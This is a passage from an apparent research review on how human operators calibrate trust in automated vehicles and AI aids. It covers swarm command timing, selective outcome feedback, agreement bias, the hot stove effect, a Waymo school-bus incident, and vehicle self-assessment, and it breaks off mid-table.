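In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, repeated practice at managing a simulated product raised people's average scores, but complex feedback hurt experienced players as much as new ones. Knowing about the problem may not be enough either. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), the reasons people gave showed that they knew about the complications in their task, but they couldn't cope with them with either of two feedback formats. This is some reason to doubt the encouraging result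 from simulated learners, which did well once they estimated the length of a delay correctly.

Robot swarms are an extreme case, because a new command can undo the progress of the last one. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a field to find targets. When the operator sends a heading, each robot's heading is off by a random amount, so the swarm scatters at first. Every two seconds, each robot then adjusts its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings, until they all agree. If the operator sees the scatter and sends a new heading, the swarm scatters again. The researchers call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while *neglect benevolence*.

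They also tested a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, so operators had to wait 20 seconds to see a command take effect:

| Condition | Heading commands sent | Targets found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Delay, with a display predicting the robots' positions | 18.9 | 18.9 |

With the delay, people sent fewer commands and the swarm held together better, as expected from neglect benevolence. But people still found fewer targets, so sending fewer commands did not make up for the harm the delay caused. With the predictive display, the number of targets found did not differ reliably from the number without delay.

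Operators could also switch on a rule that kept the robots properly spaced. They often did so before they could have seen the effect of their last heading command, so if the swarm then went off course, they had no good way to tell which command was responsible. Operators who used the spacing rule most also had swarms that strayed further from the intended heading. An operator could easily blame the robots for these errors, although the experiment did not measure trust or blame.

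It's not obvious how long to wait. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of mathematical systems and gave a method for calculating the best moment for a command. They argue that people have limited ability to judge this moment and could use automated help. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to get close to the best timing, and that displays showing how much the robots agree can help.

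### When one faulty vehicle lowers trust in the others

An operator with several vehicles can also blame the wrong one, or all of them. In the *pull-down effect*, one faulty unit lowers people's trust in units that work well. Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* traces this effect to a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, in which errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered trust in the reliable parts. The alternative is *component-specific trust*, where people judge each unit on its own record.

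de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, present results from an experiment in which about 160 people supervised four simulated drones that identified targets automatically. In one condition all four were always right. In another, one drone was right only 70% of the time. The researchers told some participants how well the drones were performing and left the others uninformed. Everyone could check a drone's images before accepting its answer.

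The informed participants trusted the faulty drone much less than the other three. But they also trusted those three less, and checked them more often, than people did when all four drones were perfect. This pull-down effect appeared only when people knew that something was wrong. The uninformed participants, whose position is similar to that of many remote operators, made no reliable distinction between the drones in either trust or checking.

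In this experiment the pull-down was an error, because the other three drones never made a mistake. In real fleets some of it can be justified. Suppose an operator believes each of four drones is 95% reliable, and then one fails badly. If there is a 30% chance that the cause is a software fault they all share, which would make each of them 70% reliable, the estimate for the other three should fall to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%. If the cause is a cracked propeller on one drone, the estimate for the others should hardly change. The right amount of pull-down therefore depends on the cause, which the operator may not know.

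*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, found that fighter pilots largely resisted the effect. According to Dolan (2024), *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, 13 experienced pilots each flew six missions with four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone misbehaved. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose a drone to strike a ground target. The pilots found the faulty drone more mentally demanding to work with, but their trust in the other three did not fall significantly. Giving the drones different names and supposedly different capabilities made no clear difference.

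With 13 pilots, the study could have missed a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that it needs replication. Expertise could plausibly explain the result, but no novices flew the same missions for comparison. The task also made it unusually easy to identify the faulty drone. According to Mator and Piper's slides, that drone visibly lagged behind the formation, then corrected itself, and a pilot who didn't report the error within 20 seconds heard about it over the headset. Because these pilots knew almost at once which drone had failed and how, their result can't show whether experts would keep trusting the good vehicles if they learned hours later only that something had gone wrong.

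## Relying on automation when outcomes are missing or selectively seen

Operators who never learn whether a vehicle's past decisions were right must still decide whether to send it out again. They can compare its decisions with their own judgement, or assume it is doing well because it raises no alarm and nobody complains. These signs carry some information, but two operators who rely on them can judge the same vehicle very differently.

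### Two views of the same 1,000 tasks

Suppose a vehicle does 1,000 tasks and chooses the wrong action in 50 of them. It flags 60 tasks for a person to check, including 30 of the 50 it got wrong.

| | Tasks | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Flagged | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 940 | 20 | 2.1% |

Someone who sees only the flagged tasks, as a robotaxi's remote agent mostly does, finds errors in half of them. If they assume the vehicle fails this often on all tasks, they estimate its reliability at 50% when it is 95%. If they instead count every unflagged task as a success, they find 30 errors in 1,000 tasks and estimate its reliability at 97%, which is 2 percentage points too high.

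The second belief is much closer to the truth, but it can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose an unnoticed error costs 100 times as much as a check that would catch it. Checking every unflagged task is then worthwhile if more than 1% of them contain errors. The true figure is 2.1%, but an operator who takes silence as success thinks it is zero and never checks. Even a random check of 50 unflagged tasks might not change their mind, because it would find no errors about a third of the time.

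Both people can also misread a change. If the unflagged errors double from 20 to 40, neither sees a difference. If engineers instead stop the vehicle from flagging 20 of the tasks it was already getting right, the flagged tasks fall to 40 but still include 30 errors. The remote agent now sees an error rate of 75%, although the vehicle makes no more mistakes and needs less help.

However, *Constructivist Coding*, a study of decision-making with selective feedback, found that such feedback did not impair performance, contrary to a common concern. Participants reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw. A remote operator who knows that the car mostly requests help when it is stuck could correct for the selection in a similar way. But this works only if the general knowledge is right. An operator who fills in the 940 missing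 outcomes using the success rate they already assume will learn nothing from them, and may feel much more certain of that rate.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

A drone inspector who looks at the same photographs as the software can count how often they agree with it. Suppose there are two possible answers, the software is right with probability *p*, the inspector is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

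chance of agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

An inspector who is right 80% of the time agrees with 90%-reliable software in 74% of cases, and with 60%-reliable software in 56%. Agreement is therefore a weak sign of the software's accuracy. But an inspector who is guessing agrees half the time, however good the software is. This is a problem because people often need help most where their own judgement is worst. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* makes this point about chatbots, which people mostly consult about things they don't already know.

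The formula also fails when the inspector and the software make the same mistakes. If both take shadows for cracks, they will often agree on wrong answers.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use agreement in this way. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They then saw a computer model's prediction and could change their answer, but never learned the correct answer. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. Each participant got one of three models, which agreed with the majority's view in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three models were correct in 70% of them.

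Ten harder cases followed, in which the three models gave identical predictions. People whose model had agreed with them more were more likely to switch to its answer (p = 0.006), whether that answer was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate. The difference between the lowest and highest levels of agreement was about half a standard deviation. Agreement often goes with accuracy, so their behaviour made some sense, but the researchers had deliberately removed that connection.

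In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. People relied more on the model with the higher score, and earlier agreement with the model no longer had a clear overall effect. This is encouraging for operators who get only a one-line summary of a mission, because it shows that a single number can displace a misleading impression. However, the difference in reliance was modest, at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, even though the less accurate model made two and a half times as many errors.

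Among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those who had often disagreed with it relied on it slightly more than those who had mostly agreed. Lu and Yin suggest that the people who often disagreed had begun to doubt their own ability. The difference could be due to chance, but the reasoning is sound, because an operator who keeps disagreeing with a vehicle that turns out to be right has reason to doubt their own judgement as well as to trust the vehicle.

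The third experiment varied how confident people felt about the cases in which they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on cases they felt confident about reduced people's reliance on the model only if they had also felt confident about the cases where they agreed. This result is less secure because, to make the groups comparable, the researchers excluded nearly a quarter of the 402 participants based on how often they had agreed with the model, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

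*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports three experiments in which people chose between an accurate adviser and one who agreed with them. In two of the experiments, with 64 and 29 people, participants received no feedback, and neither adviser was more popular overall. Some people always chose the accurate adviser, some always chose the agreeable one, and others were in between. In the third, 31 people received feedback and chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

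More experience with automation may not help people judge it if they don't see the outcomes. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received "Over 21" or "Under 21" recommendations from an AI system without explicit feedback, and as a group they showed no learning during the experiment. How much they changed their views seemed to depend on their confidence and on whether the recommendation matched what they already thought. Likewise, an operator who has run a hundred missions without learning the outcomes may have little more basis for judging the vehicle than one who has run ten.

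### When a checker confirms a mistake

Agreement between a person and automation can be particularly harmful when the automation is meant to check the person's work. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pharmacist who puts the wrong drug in a bottle and an AI scanner that then misidentifies the drug as the right one.

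They tested a similar situation with 35 students, who each did 60 puzzles. In each puzzle, the student picked which of five pictures showed a rotated version of the object in a reference picture. An AI system then displayed the object it recognised in the chosen picture, and the student confirmed or rejected their choice. Sometimes the student had chosen wrongly and the AI mistakenly displayed the reference object, which falsely confirmed the choice. Students then rejected their wrong choice only 24% of the time, compared with 63% when the AI mistook a wrong choice for some other object. They also decided faster after a false confirmation, in 3.3 seconds instead of 4.8.

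This comparison probably makes false confirmation look worse than a comparison with no checker would. When the AI system displays a wrong object that doesn't match the reference, students still get a hint that they chose wrongly. That hint pushed them towards the right answer, so the 63% may be higher than they would have managed unaided.

Trust fell by an average of 7.0 points on the rating scale after a false confirmation and by 0.8 after the other kind of error, which fits the outcome bias found in other experiments. The students saw the correct answer after every puzzle, but a drone inspector who passes a cracked insulator, and whose software agrees, may never learn about the crack. That inspector would have no reason to trust the software less, and might trust it more because it agreed. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test what happens when answers are withheld.

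### How avoiding the automation stops the learning

Operators' own choices also determine which outcomes they can see. A shore operator who takes control whenever another ship comes close never learns whether the automation would have avoided it. Denrell and March (2001) analysed the general problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then never sits on a cold one either. People repeat what has worked, so they rarely retry an option that starts badly by chance, and may not discover that it is better than it looked.

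Suppose many operators try a new survey mode that succeeds 80% of the time, while the old one succeeds 70% of the time. Each operator tries the new mode five times and abandons it for good if it succeeds three times or fewer, because that is below the old mode's rate. About 26% of them abandon it through bad luck. These operators have seen an average success rate of 55% and get no further results to correct that estimate. The others keep using the new mode and eventually estimate its reliability at about 80%. The average estimate across all the operators is about 73%, even though each operator counted correctly.

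Overestimates don't last in the same way. An operator who overrates a mode keeps using it, and if the results reach the operator, they bring the estimate down.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if a bad start only makes people use an option less. His formula for its average size applies when results are scores that follow a bell curve, such as ratings of survey quality:

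bias = −*σ*√*k*(*h* − *l*) / [√(2π)(*k* + *h*)(*k* + *l*)]

Here *k* is the number of initial results, *h* is the number of further results after an above-average start, *l* is the number after a below-average start, and *σ* is the standard deviation of a single result. With *k* = 2, *h* = 10 and *l* = 1, the average estimate is 0.14 standard deviations too low, and about 59% of people underestimate the option. The first two results make up a sixth of the evidence after a good start but two-thirds after a bad one, so early bad luck affects the final estimate much more than early good luck. The bias disappears if the operator fixes the number of trials in advance, so that *h* equals *l*.

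A statistically ideal learner, who takes the amount of evidence into account, does better. Denrell shows that such learners are right on average across many options, but most still end up with an estimate below the options' average value.

Delayed feedback can reduce this bias. If the operators in the example get their results in batches of 20, they can't abandon the new mode after five tasks, and only about 9% of them will see a success rate below 70% in the first batch. But they would also have to use a bad mode 20 times before finding out. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower learning makes people less likely to abandon good options that start badly but also makes them persist longer with poor ones.

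Denrell says experiments support the hot stove effect, but none of the evidence he cites concerns vehicle operators. Operators may fill in missing outcomes from general knowledge, as the participants in *Constructivist Coding* did, whereas in these models people learn only from results they have seen.

### A school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the Austin case mentioned earlier, in which a remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other vehicles then passed the bus.

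A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind the car followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The NTSB's account doesn't indicate whether or when the agent learned that the answer was wrong. Even if the agent was still connected when the car moved off, the immediate result would have been a moving car and no collision, just as after a correct answer. The agent could have learned of the mistake from one of Waymo's later reviews, but nothing published shows whether that happened. The NTSB released its account seven weeks after the incident.

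The bus carried cameras that photograph vehicles failing to stop, so there was evidence that didn't depend on a crash or on the agent's own view. Reports from the school district had already provided similar feedback about the fleet. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year before Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December for a software update. The district had also reported five incidents in November that followed an earlier update meant to solve the problem. Without those reports, Waymo might have assumed that the earlier update had worked.

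However, the cameras are also selective, because they capture failures but not the times when a car waits correctly. Nineteen illegal passes would be an error rate of 9.5% if Waymo's cars had met 200 stopped buses, and about 0.1% if they had met 20,000. The count is good evidence of a problem that needs fixing, but an operator can't use it to judge how reliable the cars are around school buses.

People could also easily blame the wrong part of the system. Waymo said in December that a software issue had contributed to cars stopping for a bus and then driving on. In January, a Waymo car did the same thing after a person gave it a wrong answer. Someone who knows only that another Waymo car passed a bus can't tell these cases apart. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the January incident when it published its account.

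### How much feedback helps when it arrives

If missing outcomes cause these problems, providing outcomes should help. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who sorted intact products from faulty ones on a screen with advice from an automated alarm. For half the students, the alarm was more accurate than they were, and for the other half, less accurate. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

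The researchers measured how well people separated good products from bad. Assuming no preference for either answer, their results correspond to these percentages of correct decisions:

| | With the better alarm | With the worse alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 90% | 70% |
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| Together, without feedback | 84% | 79% |
| Together, with feedback | 89% | 79% |

With feedback, students who had the better alarm came close to matching the alarm's accuracy. Students with the worse alarm should have ignored it, but they used it and did worse than students working alone. Feedback didn't correct this. It increased students' use of the alarm overall, with no clear sign that the increase was smaller for the worse alarm.

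One possible reason is that people who are told "you were wrong" don't learn how they would have done without the alarm. Using the worse alarm led to only about five extra errors in 200 decisions, which would be very hard to notice. A vehicle operator has the same problem, because a mission's outcome doesn't show what the alternative would have achieved.

The students' trust ratings were about the same with and without feedback, although their behaviour differed. Everyone had received feedback during training, including on 80 decisions made with the alarm. The group without feedback therefore resembled operators who train with known answers and then work without them. The experiment measured the benefit of continuing feedback after training, and people who had never had any might have gained more from it.

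Outcome feedback also seems to affect reliance more than explanations do. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, ran two experiments with 800 and 711 people, who predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. Each person made a prediction, saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their own. Some people also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI system, either in general or for that couple. Some learned the actual outcome after each case. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

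weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI system's prediction)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Outcome feedback raised the weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by at most half as much, and not reliably.

This is a measure of reliance, although Ahn and colleagues call it "behavioral trust". Relying more on the AI system was generally right, because it was more accurate than the participants on average. Its advice reduced people's prediction errors by 14.6% when they had neither feedback nor charts, and by 18.5% when they had feedback alone. The extra benefit of feedback was statistically reliable in the first experiment but not in the second. After advice had made a prediction worse, people with feedback gave the next piece of advice less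 weight, and their next prediction tended to be less accurate. The experiments did not test whether feedback would teach people to rely less on a bad AI system.

Results are less encouraging in experiments where the automation's reliability changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people used an automated aid to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, and got no feedback. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of 10 percentage points. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), another 80 people did a similar task with the same changes in reliability, but received the correct answer after every trial. Their trust did not follow reliability, contrary to what Holland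 and Neyedli expected.

They suggest that feedback stabilised trust, because trust had fallen in both groups of an earlier experiment without feedback by Rittenberg and colleagues. But trust had also stayed flat in the 2024 experiment, which had no feedback either. The three experiments also differ in other ways:

| Experiment | Feedback | When people answered | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | None | Once | Fell in both groups |
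| Holland and colleagues | None | Before and after seeing the advice | No clear change |
| Holland and Neyedli | After every trial | Once, after seeing the advice | No clear change, but higher if the aid started out reliable |

Holland and colleagues acknowledge that having to answer first may change how people see the advice. They also excluded 59 of their 139 recruits, mostly or entirely because of low accuracy, while the 2025 paper mentions no such exclusions. Any of these differences could have affected trust. The evidence that people trusted the aid more if it started out reliable may also be weaker than it looks, because the published test appears to treat each person's results from different stages as coming from separate people.

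In the 2025 experiment, people performed better when the aid was more reliable, but this doesn't show that they adjusted their reliance. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time without the aid and follows it on half of the trials, whatever its reliability. Their accuracy would still rise from about 58% with a 50% reliable aid to about 83% with a perfect one.

The 2024 experiment measured reliance directly by counting how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Switching rose by about 2 percentage points per stage as the aid improved and fell by about 3 as it declined. Neither trend was statistically reliable alone, but the difference between them was. People could have adjusted their reliance without feedback by noticing how often the aid agreed with their first answers. Someone who is right 70% of the time would agree with a perfect aid on 70% of trials,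 but with an aid that is right half the time on only 50%.

These flat trust ratings seem to conflict with the ship-classification experiments, in which students' estimates did follow an aid's reliability. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. The students estimated a probability, while Holland and Neyedli's participants rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated system". Someone could notice that an aid has dropped from 90% to 80% and still agree with that statement. The ship aid's reliability also changed by as much as 40 points at once, which is easier to notice than a 10-point step.

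Both Wiczorek and Meyer, and Ahn and colleagues, randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, but they didn't change the automation's reliability during their experiments. The colour experiments changed the reliability, but in each one either all participants received the same feedback or none received any. None of this work involved operators of remote vehicles. Holland and colleagues suspected in 2024 that even delayed feedback would help people judge their own abilities, but the 2025 experiment tested only immediate feedback.

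## Reports from the vehicle that stand in for outcomes

When a vehicle's last results are still on board or nobody will ever check them, the vehicle can still send the operator an estimate of its chance of success on the next task. This *self-assessment* arrives before the task and uses little bandwidth. Five levels of confidence need only three bits, so even an acoustic modem could send an updated level with every status message. But the operator then relies on an estimate from the system being judged, with no outcome yet to check it against.

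### How a vehicle estimates its own chances

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, describe a method for a small uncrewed aircraft. The operator first picks a result that matters and sets a minimum standard, such as visiting at least three targets. Software then simulates the mission 25 times with varied starting conditions, compares each simulated result with the standard, and calculates a score:

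confidence score = (*U* − *D*) / (*U* + *D*)

*U* adds up the flights that meet the standard, and *D* adds up the flights that fall short. Flights further from the standard count for more. With a standard of three targets, a flight that visits three adds 1 to *U* and a flight that visits four adds 2. A flight that visits two adds 1 to *D*, and one that visits none adds 3. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the operator would see it as one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good".

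The same label can apply to different probabilities of success. Suppose 4 of the 25 simulated flights visit four targets, 10 visit three, 6 visit two, 3 visit one and 2 visit none. *U* and *D* are both 18, so the score is 0, or "fair", and 56% of the flights meet the standard. If 19 flights visit exactly three targets and 6 visit none, the score is 0.03, also "fair", but 76% meet the standard. An operator whose alternative succeeds 70% of the time should use the aircraft only in the second case, but can't tell from the label which case applies.

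Conlon and colleagues tested the algorithm but not its effect on people. They simulated one-minute missions with six targets, in calm air and in a wind of 7 metres per second. In calm air, the aircraft almost always visited three targets and finished with an average of 52% of its battery. In the wind, it visited an average of 2.5 targets and finished with 27%, so the label for finishing with at least 40% of the battery went from "very good" to "very bad". The paper describes "very bad" as a high certainty of failure, but the simulated results varied so much that the aircraft would probably finish with at least 40% on about a quarter of windy flights.

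The researchers did not check the scores against a separate set of flights, real or simulated. Their results show that the score responds to wind, as an accurate score must, but not that it is accurate. Twenty-five simulations are also too few for a cautious owner, because even with a perfect simulator, 25 successes out of 25 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

A forecast made before launch also becomes outdated when the weather changes or the operator adds a task, so the vehicle needs to revise it during the mission. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, studied this for ground robots, which can stop while the software revises the forecast and the supervisor reconsiders. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. In the 2025 tests, the simulations took about 47 seconds for a 60-second mission,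 which would leave little time to act on a revised forecast. A vehicle under ice might have enough time to revise its forecast but be unable to send it.

### What people do with the estimate

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested an earlier version of the method on 155 people recruited online. Each had to get a simulated ground robot across a map that showed only the area near the robot and the places it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself, or abort the task, and they could switch control at any time.

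Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence. Some participants got a report based on 100 simulations of the task, and others got a label picked at random. The simulation-based reports led to significantly fewer failures than no report. Participants also aborted more often when they had a report, which may explain some of the improvement. Aborting can be a good decision when a robot is expensive, but it leaves the mission incomplete.

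"Bad" or "very bad" reports led people to do more of the driving themselves, and good reports led them to leave more of it to the robot. Their trust ratings rose only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance. The researchers' conclusion that reports align trust with the robot's proficiency therefore rests on how much people relied on the robot, not on their trust ratings.

Participants also tended to follow the random reports. They saw the result of every task immediately, but with only about four tasks in each set, they had little chance to discover that the reports were random. An operator who waits days for each result would take much longer to find out.

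Better self-assessment can also change trust when the automation's accuracy stays the same. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) compared two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time and requested help when their confidence was low. The first took its confidence from the probability its network assigned to its answer, which is often high even for wrong answers. The second used an additional network trained to recognise the classifier's mistakes. People trusted the second classifier about 40% more, and the team performed about 5% better. Only eight people took part in each of the two rounds, and they could review the classifier's answer straight after every image.

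A classifier that requests help with the right images is more useful than an equally accurate one that does not, because people can rely on it more selectively. Higher trust in it may therefore be justified, though it would be an error if trust meant only a belief about the overall success rate.

### Prompts triggered by the operator's choices

Operators may not act on a confidence report even when it's on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, propose watching what the operator does and stepping in only when it looks wrong. Let *A* be the automation's chance of success and *M* the operator's own chance by hand. Let *A*′ and *M*′ be what the operator believes these to be. Then:

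over-trust: *A*′ > *M*′, but *A* < *M*

under-trust: *A*′ < *M*′, but *A* > *M*

The software can't measure the operator's beliefs directly, so it infers them from whether the operator chooses automatic or manual. It also needs an independent estimate of whether *A* or *M* is larger. In the experiment, it showed a prompt when a person made the wrong choice and had also done so in at least one of the previous two choices.

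The analysis covered 116 people who flew a simulated drone along a road and checked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose between automatic and manual inspection. The automation was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints, until a thunderstorm reduced this to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the automation's reliability throughout. Participants never learned the correct answers, because a real drone wouldn't have them either. This makes the experiment unusually relevant to remote inspection.

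| Prompt | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections later in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Animated drone with eyes | 20% | 37% |
| Text: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% |

People were right in over 80% of their manual inspections during the storm, so they should have stopped using the automation. Without a prompt, they hardly changed their behavior, despite the thunder and the indicator. Only the text prompt led to reliably more manual inspections than no prompt. People who saw it were also better at distinguishing potholes from intact road, though their higher overall accuracy (72% versus 60%) could have been due to chance.

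The prompts were always right about which method was better, because the researchers had set the automation's reliability. On a real mission, someone has to estimate each method's success rate, and a bad estimate would prompt the operator to abandon a good choice. The prompts were also close to instructions, so people may have obeyed them without changing their view of the drone. A person may also choose the automation because it's faster, as it was in this experiment, without thinking it's more accurate.

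Okamura (2020), *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, reports a second experiment in which the automation's reliability switched between 88% and 50% every eight checkpoints. When reliability started high, people who got the text prompt raised their share of manual inspections from 19% to 50% and then cut it to 22%. Without prompts, the share stayed between 23% and 28%. When reliability started low, people adjusted even without prompts, from 46% to 32% and then to 63%. Prompts may therefore matter most after a run of good performance. This comparison is only suggestive, because the 70 participants were split among four groups, with separate tests for each group.

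Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, object that the rule counts wrong choices but ignores which tasks the person has seen the automation fail at. Their software predicts how likely a person is to use the automation with and without a cue (in their experiment, the automation's confidence). It favours whichever option brings that likelihood closer to the automation's chance of success. Suppose the automation has a 30% chance of success, and the person has an 80% chance of using it without the cue and a 40% chance with it. The cue cuts the gap from 50 percentage points to 10, so the software shows it.

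In a test with 52 people who read distorted characters with help from an AI system, leaving out cues selected by the software did little harm to people's decisions. An earlier group did worse as the researchers left out more cues at random. But matching how often people use automation to how often it succeeds is a poor target in general. Someone who succeeds 80% of the time by hand should never use automation that succeeds 60% of the time, and using it for 60% of tasks would reduce their success rate to 68%. The problem was probably small in this experiment because the AI system's chance of success on a given image was usually close to 0 or 100%.

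Showing fewer cues may also keep people paying attention to them. *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, a 2022 MIT thesis by Forsey-Smerek, tested cues that appear when a change in the task or surroundings should alter how much someone trusts the automation. The 64 participants generally found the cues helpful but not necessary, and found them less useful when they came too often. Problems with how the experiment was run prevented firm conclusions about whether the cues improved calibration.

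### An alert that discouraged intervention

A message meant to attract the operator's attention can have the opposite effect. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor three to nine automated vehicles at a time on video. They had to spot stuck vehicles and pass them to another operator. Each video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a short message explaining the stop. After 10 seconds the border turned amber.

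Bogg and Birrell left the amber alert out of some stops at the end of each session, expecting people to miss more stuck vehicles without it. People instead intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't. The alert therefore prevented needless interventions but also some useful ones.

The researchers suggest that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle stands still, and that the alert reassured them that the vehicle was "aware" of its situation. A simpler explanation, based on the instructions, is that the display looked faulty without the alert, so intervening was sensible. The instructions defined amber as a stop that was probably temporary, and green as not stopped. When the alert was missing, the border stayed green beside a running timer, so the two signals conflicted.

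Messages had a stronger effect than the border. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle requested help and held back 94% of the time when it didn't. They also intervened more the longer a stop lasted. Over half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when participants couldn't see whether anything was progressing. One participant said they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate as time passed without news. An update such as "passenger boarding" would help if it were accurate, but if the vehicle were actually stuck, the update could delay the help it needs.

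### Explaining a change of plan

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of reassurance when a robot did something unexpected. In a virtual military mission, 82 people followed a four-legged robot to a supply drop. They had practised a route over a bridge, but during the mission the robot left that route. For half of them, the robot gave spoken updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the other half, it turned without speaking.

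Trust stayed stable among people who heard the explanation and fell among the rest, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a 7-point scale. Half the participants then read that they had arrived two minutes early, and the other half read that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed. The outcome changed trust by similar amounts whether or not participants had heard the explanation, and afterwards the two outcome groups were 1.6 points apart.

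The explanation was wrong for the participants whose mission failed, because the riverbed had not fully dried. They had no way to know this before they saw the outcome, and until then their trust did not differ reliably from that of participants who had heard the same explanation when it was true. In the experiment, participants learned the outcome when they reached the river, but a remote operator might go on trusting a wrong explanation for days.

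The participants, mostly students, walked beside the robot and could not overrule it. The silent robot lacked a voice as well as an explanation, so the missing voice could account for part of the difference in trust. But spoken updates made no clear difference during the practice mission, so the explanation itself probably mattered.

### When the vehicle's confidence is wrong

A vehicle's forecast can contain the same errors that cause the vehicle to fail. An underwater vehicle that misjudges its position will simulate the rest of the dive from the wrong place, and running 1,000 simulations instead of 25 won't correct the error. The framework behind the 2025 aircraft work includes a separate check on whether the vehicle's model matches real conditions well enough, but the experiments tested only the forecast of outcomes.

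In the earlier worked example, a vehicle's reliability falls from 90% to 60%. Suppose the cause is a fault its simulator doesn't include, so it goes on reporting 90%. The operator combines the report with an estimate learned from results:

belief = *k* × reported confidence + (1 − *k*) × own estimate

Here *k* is the weight the operator gives the report. Even after the operator's own estimate has fallen all the way to 60%, their belief is still 60% + *k* × 30%. If the alternative succeeds 70% of the time, an operator whose *k* is above 1/3 will not switch to it, no matter how many results come in.

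With the same learning rate as in that example, giving the report a quarter of the weight delays the switch from 11 tasks to 21 when results are immediate, and from 31 to 41 when they come 20 tasks late. This calculation assumes that the weight never changes, but real operators could learn to discount a bad report.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can. In each of 50 trials, 200 people saw an AI system's answer to a visual question and its stated confidence, then judged whether the answer was right. The picture gave no useful clue, so they had to learn what the confidence meant. They received the correct answer immediately after each judgement. The AI system was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence was misleading in three of them:

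| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
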